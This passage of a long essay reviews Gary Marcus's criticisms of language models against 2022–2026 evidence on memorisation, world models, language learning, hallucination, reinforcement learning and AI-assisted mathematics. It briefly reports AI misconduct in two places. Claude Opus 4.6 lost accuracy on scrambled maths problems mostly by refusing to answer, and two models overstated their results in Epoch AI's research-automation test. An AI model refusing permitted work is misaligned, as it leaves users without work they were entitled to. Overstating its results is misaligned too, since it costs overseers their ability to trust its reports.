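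To measure memorisation, they gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and told it to continue word for word. The last column of the table gives the share of riddles that each model reproduced almost exactly.

| | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Originals recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
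| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Average of all nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 25% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

The more familiar a model was with a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. In 91% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that wasn't there. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, had found the same problem in older models, which often gave the standard solution to a logic puzzle even when the researchers had changed the puzzle so that this solution no longer worked.

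This is good evidence for Marcus's view that language models match familiar patterns instead of reading the text they are given. But it doesn't show that they have to, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many of the riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still got 86% of the altered ones right. Fascendini and colleagues also ran every model without its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering, while the people had as long as they liked. A fairer comparison would have let the models use that mode.

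In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) did let models reason at length. They scrambled competition maths problems in 13 ways, such as spelling words backwards or running the text up and down the columns of a grid, and usually told the model how to undo the scrambling. Accuracy fell by an average of only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about half for some smaller models. Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. The best models evidently don't need a problem to be in its usual form. They may still have reproduced some memorised answers after unscrambling the problems, since the originals were public.

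### Looking for a world model inside the network

A test score can't show how a model reached its answer, so researchers have also looked inside the networks. Marcus wrote in The Gradient that tracking objects and events over time "lies outside the scope of GPT-2", which he blamed on the lack of a world model. If a network trained only on prediction does track events, its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, should contain some record of the current situation.

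The best-known experiment uses the board game Othello. Each move adds a disc and flips some of the opponent's discs, so working out what is on the board means following the whole game. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, went through four steps:

1. They trained a small GPT-style network to predict the next move in 20 million randomly generated games. Each game was just a list of squares, such as "E3, D3, C4". They gave the network neither the rules nor a picture of the board.
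2. They checked whether its predictions were legal moves. Its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The rate was still just 0.02% when they left a quarter of all possible games out of the training data, so memorisation can't explain the result.
3. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to work out from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares. With activations from an untrained network, it was wrong about 26% of them, so it was not simply working out the board by itself.
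4. They edited the activations until the probe reported that a particular disc had changed colour. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position. Without the edit, its predictions had 2.68 errors when judged against that board.

The editing step matters most because a probe can find information that a network never uses. Here, changing the internal board changed the predictions, so the network was using it. This refutes any general claim that a network trained only to predict a sequence can't learn to track events. It doesn't show that GPT-2 kept track of cookies, because Othello has strict rules and the list of moves records everything that happens, whereas a story leaves most things unsaid.

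Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found a similar mechanism in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that reads ordinary language. They tested the model on short stories. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Bob believes is in the bottle. They found that the model labels each character, container and drink by its order in the story. To answer, it finds the label that goes with Bob and the bottle, then uses that label to retrieve the drink. When the researchers transplanted labels from one story to another, the answer changed as predicted.

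The label works like a variable, so it is quite close to what Marcus said was missing. The network learned it in training, without anyone building it in. However, Llama's developers had also trained it to follow instructions, so it is a less pure test of what a network can learn from prediction than the Othello network.

Other experiments suggest that these internal models can be shallow. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of simulated planets until it predicted their positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. The predicted forces did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and they implied different laws for different samples of solar systems. They also took a network trained to predict Othello moves and retrained it to output the board. The boards it produced were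 often wrong but allowed the same legal next moves as the real ones.

A network trained on prediction therefore seems to learn as much of a world model as it needs to predict its training data. This is sometimes a real record of the situation that other parts of the network use, and sometimes a set of shortcuts that fail on a new task. Marcus was wrong if he meant that learning to predict words can never lead a network to track events, but he still has a point that good predictions don't guarantee it.

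### What a child brings

Marcus took GPT-2's failures as evidence for innate structure. Later models learned grammar without anyone building it in, which could be taken as evidence against innate structure. Chomsky and others argued that this success provides no evidence about people, because a language model would learn an impossible language, one that no human community could speak, just as easily as a real one.

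Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this claim by training small versions of GPT-2 from scratch on about 100 million words of English, in normal and altered versions. In some altered versions, they shuffled the words of each sentence. In another, they put the marker for a singular or plural verb four words after the verb, so that the learner had to count. The networks learned normal English more efficiently than the impossible versions, and had the most trouble with random shuffling. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, extended the test to 12 languages. GPT-2 usually found the real language easier than its altered versions, but its results did not cleanly separate all the real languages from all the impossible ones.

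These results are a problem for Chomsky's argument, but also for Marcus's use of GPT-2 as a nearly blank slate. If a network learns some languages more easily than others, it has biases before training, though much weaker and more general ones than a universal grammar. Futrell and Mahowald (2025) take a sensible middle position in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*. They argue that language models should change linguists' minds about how much structure a learner can pick up from examples, but don't replace theories of what that structure is or how people process it.

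The amount of data is a better argument for nativism. BabyLM, an annual contest, limits entrants to at most 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by early adolescence. In *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024) reported that the winning model picked the grammatical sentence from a pair about 86% of the time. On a test of basic world knowledge, such as where a piano is after someone facing it turns left, it scored only about 58%, when guessing would score 50%. So a network can learn most of the grammar these tests measure from about as many words as a child hears, but very little about the world.

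Even this comparison favors the networks, because entrants could train on the same text many times and children speak well long before they have heard 100 million words. But children can also see the things people talk about, such as a piano, and people answer and correct them. The gap in data shows that children have something these networks lack, which could be innate concepts, senses, social contact or some combination.

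McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, showed that a better starting point can partly make up for limited data. They first trained a network on many small artificial languages to give it useful expectations about what a language is like. It could then learn a new language from far fewer examples than an ordinary network needed. This supports the nativist idea that a learner with little data benefits from built-in expectations, but it doesn't show that people have the particular expectations Chomsky or Marcus proposed.

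Nativism about people is therefore compatible with everything GPT-4 and its successors can do. Pinker argued in 2022 that it would be.

### Reliability

Marcus's complaint about reliability doesn't depend on any particular prompt. In October 2026, before the US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) that 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, though the nonprofit said it got similar results on the website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers.

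A one-in-seven error rate is bad for questions like these, which have definite answers that people act on, but it isn't much evidence about understanding. A chatbot that gives last year's deadline may have understood the question but have outdated information.

Some of Golsefid's results are closer to Marcus's original complaint. As well as rewording the maths problems, Golsefid made some of them impossible to answer. The models flagged 92% to 95% of the questions that lacked a necessary fact. But when a question rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini flagged it only 7% to 8% of the time. Otherwise they usually did the arithmetic and gave a number. The instructions asked for a number, which may have encouraged this, but the models flagged missing facts under the same instructions. Phi4-mini, a small model that did worse on the ordinary problems, flagged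 47% of the impossible premises, so this kind of reliability doesn't automatically improve with ability.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of hallucination to how developers train and grade models. Training text contains many facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, that follow no pattern and appear only once or twice. A model can't work these out, and most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher. OpenAI illustrated this by comparing two of its models on hard factual questions. The older o4-mini almost always answered, and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right but only 26% wrong, because it declined to answer about half the questions.

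## Whether scaling was enough, 2023 to 2026

After GPT-4, developers kept making models bigger, but they also supplemented next-word prediction with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, long written reasoning before an answer, and tools such as proof checkers. The resulting systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, but people still disagree about whether those results are due to scaling.

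### What developers added

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training software adjusts its parameters toward the attempts that score well. Suppose it writes eight solutions to a maths problem, and a checking program finds two correct. Correct solutions score 1 and wrong ones score 0, so the average is 0.25. A common method subtracts this average from each score, leaving +0.75 for a correct solution and −0.25 for a wrong one, then changes the parameters to make the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Nobody has to write out the correct steps, but something has to check the answer, so the method suits maths and programming better than most subjects.

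OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It still produces one piece of text at a time, but it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again, and it can use more computation on harder questions. Users had got a crude version of this from GPT-3 by telling it to think step by step. Reinforcement learning made the method far more effective by strengthening whatever reasoning leads to right answers.

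To use a tool, the model writes a request, such as a short program. The software around the model runs the program and adds the output to the text the model is reading. The model can use Lean, a proof checker, in much the same way. Lean accepts a proof written in its formal language only if every step follows from axioms or theorems already proved. When Lean rejects a proof, the model can read the error message and try again.

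Reinforcement learning isn't scaling in the 2022 sense, because it changes what the training rewards, though developers have since scaled it up too. Long reasoning is closer to scaling, since much of it is extra computation, but models learn to do it well through reinforcement learning. Lean and code interpreters are separate programs that manipulate symbols in Marcus's sense. So none of the leading systems is the "bigger GPT-3" that Marcus and Aaronson had discussed.

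### Puzzles and theorems

ARC-AGI-2 is a test of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet and colleagues, who designed the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test.

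Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, puts the solver in small game-like worlds without instructions. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the worlds and the best models scored under 1%. By November, Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, so the software around a model can make a large difference to its score.

Progress in mathematics was even more surprising. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI later withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, which Leech and colleagues very roughly priced at $100 to $1,000.

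On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. Torres (2026) reported in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof on 21 November. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks, including one with a second, independently written proof checker, and his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported no errors.

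These were part of a wider run of results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

### Did prediction stall?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, holds a view close to the one Sutskever gave the New Yorker in 2019. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that the various methods AI developers use mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. On this reading, reinforcement learning and tools help a model use what it has already learned from prediction.

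Marcus thinks that prediction stopped producing progress and other methods took over. In February 2025 he wrote in Fortune that "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He pointed to signs from inside the industry, starting with remarks by the investor Marc Andreessen in November 2024. In 2022, when Marcus said that deep learning was hitting a wall, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mocked him as a "mediocre deep learning skeptic".

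Pachocki's data partly supports Marcus. He published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on computer code that they had not seen in training, measured before any reinforcement learning. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A fall from 0.99 to 0.76 reduces the model's average uncertainty from a choice among 2.7 equally likely pieces of text to a choice among 2.1. But most of that fall came in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reasoning and other training after the prediction stage.

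Anthropic scored four OpenAI models on its own index of general capability, and the comparison suggests how much those methods added. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the scores for GPT-4o and o3, and a Chinese article, *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), gives the rest of the table.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
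| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 was a larger model without o1's training in long reasoning, so it is the closest test of scaling alone after GPT-4. It scored ten points more than GPT-4o. The o3 model gained 22 points with almost no change in loss, and Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. The models differ in other ways, but these results are good evidence that scaling still worked and that reinforcement learning worked better.

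Models with published parameters show a similar pattern. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that reasoning models with the same loss still improved about half as fast as the best open models overall (margin of error 35% to 75%). The research group Epoch AI found that its index of the best models' capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

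The stall in prediction ended in early 2026, however. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that this might be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had little unseen code to test on. But the models also became much more capable in the same months, so if Marcus's wall was a limit on what prediction could achieve, it was temporary.

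### Computation or better methods?

A better training method can also lower loss, so falling loss doesn't prove that scaling is responsible. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, argued that ordinary prediction was still improving, but wished that OpenAI had plotted loss against computation. Without that plot, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from extra computation.

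Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), though a reply to the post noted that the largest Claude models may have used more.

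OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, so a model trained with 10²⁶ used roughly 300 times as many. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The effects of computation and algorithms are also hard to separate, because many improved methods help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*

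Kaplan's account counts against the scaling hypothesis, which relied on existing methods, but it gives little support to Marcus's alternative. It describes a better way to train a neural network, and the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 did not require anyone to build in variables, concepts or a grammar.

### Are the new systems hybrids?

In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (July 2025), Marcus argued that the industry had adopted his neurosymbolic approach without admitting it. o3 and Grok 4 both did better when they could write and run code, and a code interpreter is a symbolic system. The AlexNot paper (2026) further supports his approach, because adding a symbolic program raised a neural system's score on ARC-AGI-2.

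Marcus is right by the standard he used in 2020, when he counted AlphaGo and Google Search as hybrids. A language model that runs code or submits proofs to Lean is also a hybrid, and these tools make it more reliable. But his February 2020 proposal also called for explicit world models and a large store of general knowledge, and a code interpreter supplies neither. The neural network in these systems turns ordinary questions into symbols, a task at which Cyc failed, and it learned to do this by training on text and code. Marcus doesn't always treat the matter as settled in his favour. In an undated post, he wrote that "yet-to-be-developed" approaches, perhaps hybrids, might prove far more valuable than generative AI.

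His account of the mathematics depends heavily on Lean. The day after OpenAI's October release, Marcus (2026) was unusually open-minded in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, writing that the new system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or just a clever use of Lean in a field where answers are easy to verify. He complained, fairly, that OpenAI had not disclosed the architecture, the training or how Lean was involved.

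By November he was more dismissive. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing", but compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997, a feat of brute force that led to little else. He made three arguments:

1. Alpöge, a brilliant mathematician, guided Claude for months, and current AI could not have found the proof alone.
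2. The proof relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over many years.
3. Few other fields have anything like this, so the methods may not transfer to medicine, business or robotics.

The first argument is right about how Alpöge worked, though *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that he also wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument doesn't explain the October results. OpenAI's model produced most of those from a single prompt, according to Torres's summary of Quanta Magazine's reporting.

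The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because at least some of OpenAI's solutions don't look like brute force. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second. Lean can fill in routine steps, but it mostly checks proofs, and something else has to come up with the argument. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field, in two of OpenAI's solutions to very different problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026).

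Marcus's third argument is his best. Reinforcement learning needs a way to score attempts, and a proof checker can score them perfectly with little computation. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far they have. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that progress extends beyond mathematics, but the games in that test also have a clear signal for whether the player has won.

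Epoch AI tested a harder kind of problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method. Marcus's point about verification explains only part of this failure, because anyone can measure how well a training method works. But each measurement takes an expensive experiment, so a model can't try thousands of ideas as it can with Lean.

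### The forecasts and the bets

Only the safest of Scott Alexander's five forecasts from 2022 has come true. He expected that before 2030 there would be a language model that Marcus would admit was significantly better, and Marcus's praise for GPT-4 and for Claude's part in the Riemann proof should be enough to fulfil this forecast. Alexander also thought a model would probably stop making embarrassing errors in practical reasoning by then. That forecast remains open, since leading models still failed altered riddles in 2026, at least when they had no time to reason.

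His other three forecasts concern how the first general AI will be built, and Marcus accepted bets on two of them. Neither bet can be settled until both men agree that general AI exists, and Marcus denies that it does. Even then, they could still disagree about who won. Marcus bet that general AI would need symbol manipulation, but a system can use Lean without needing it. Testing whether it does would require measuring how well the same system performs without Lean.

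Marcus's offer to Aaronson about a GPT-10 that could follow films and novels is now nearly impossible to test, because no leading developer is building a model that is only a bigger GPT-3.

He has made clearer bets since. In April 2024 he offered to bet Elon Musk $1 million that AI would not be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2025. Musk didn't take the bet, and Marcus would have won. In December 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If Marcus loses, he will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If he wins, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

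Several of the tasks look achievable, such as translating proofs from ordinary mathematical language into a form that a computer can check, and learning almost any new video game within hours. But three of the ten require Pulitzer-worthy books, Oscar-worthy screenplays, and Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries, with little or no human involvement. Brundage can miss only two tasks, so he needs at least one of those three. The October mathematics is his best candidate, though the judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science. Leech and colleagues judged that at least three of the results were at the level of a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics.

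### Marcus in late 2026

Marcus now writes as much about the AI industry's finances as about intelligence. In May 2025, The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025) reported that he considered generative AI too flawed to be transformative. On 13 November 2026, Marcus argued in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) that the industry's finances were failing. He had warned in 2023 that companies training similar models on similar data would end up in price wars and make little profit. He thought events had proved him right, and cited six-month falls of 29% in Nvidia's share price and 54% in that of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. He admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected.

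These are claims about business, and they could all be true even if the models were intelligent. If several companies can build equally good models, competition will push prices down however good the models are. Marcus noted that the Riemann proof had hardly changed Anthropic's valuation, but investors may doubt that anyone will pay for number theory.

In the same article, Marcus wrote that the models are still unreliable and follow instructions poorly, and he cited studies in which companies got little return from using them. Poor returns are weak evidence about the models' ability, because a company can also use a capable model badly. Marcus allowed that the models may be improving, but doubted that they would improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested.

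Marcus also thinks the technology is dangerous. In September, *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) called for a public boycott, arguing that the leading companies were taking serious risks without public consent and had no real plan to reduce them. However, he said he didn't worry too much about extinction.

Marcus's 22 November article on the Riemann proof separated the question of money from the question of intelligence more clearly. He repeated that AI does not earn enough to justify the investment. He also argued that general AI has not arrived, because if it had, Claude would not have needed Alpöge. He held that current systems are not trustworthy enough for many uses, but he no longer disputed that they could do extraordinary things in mathematics.
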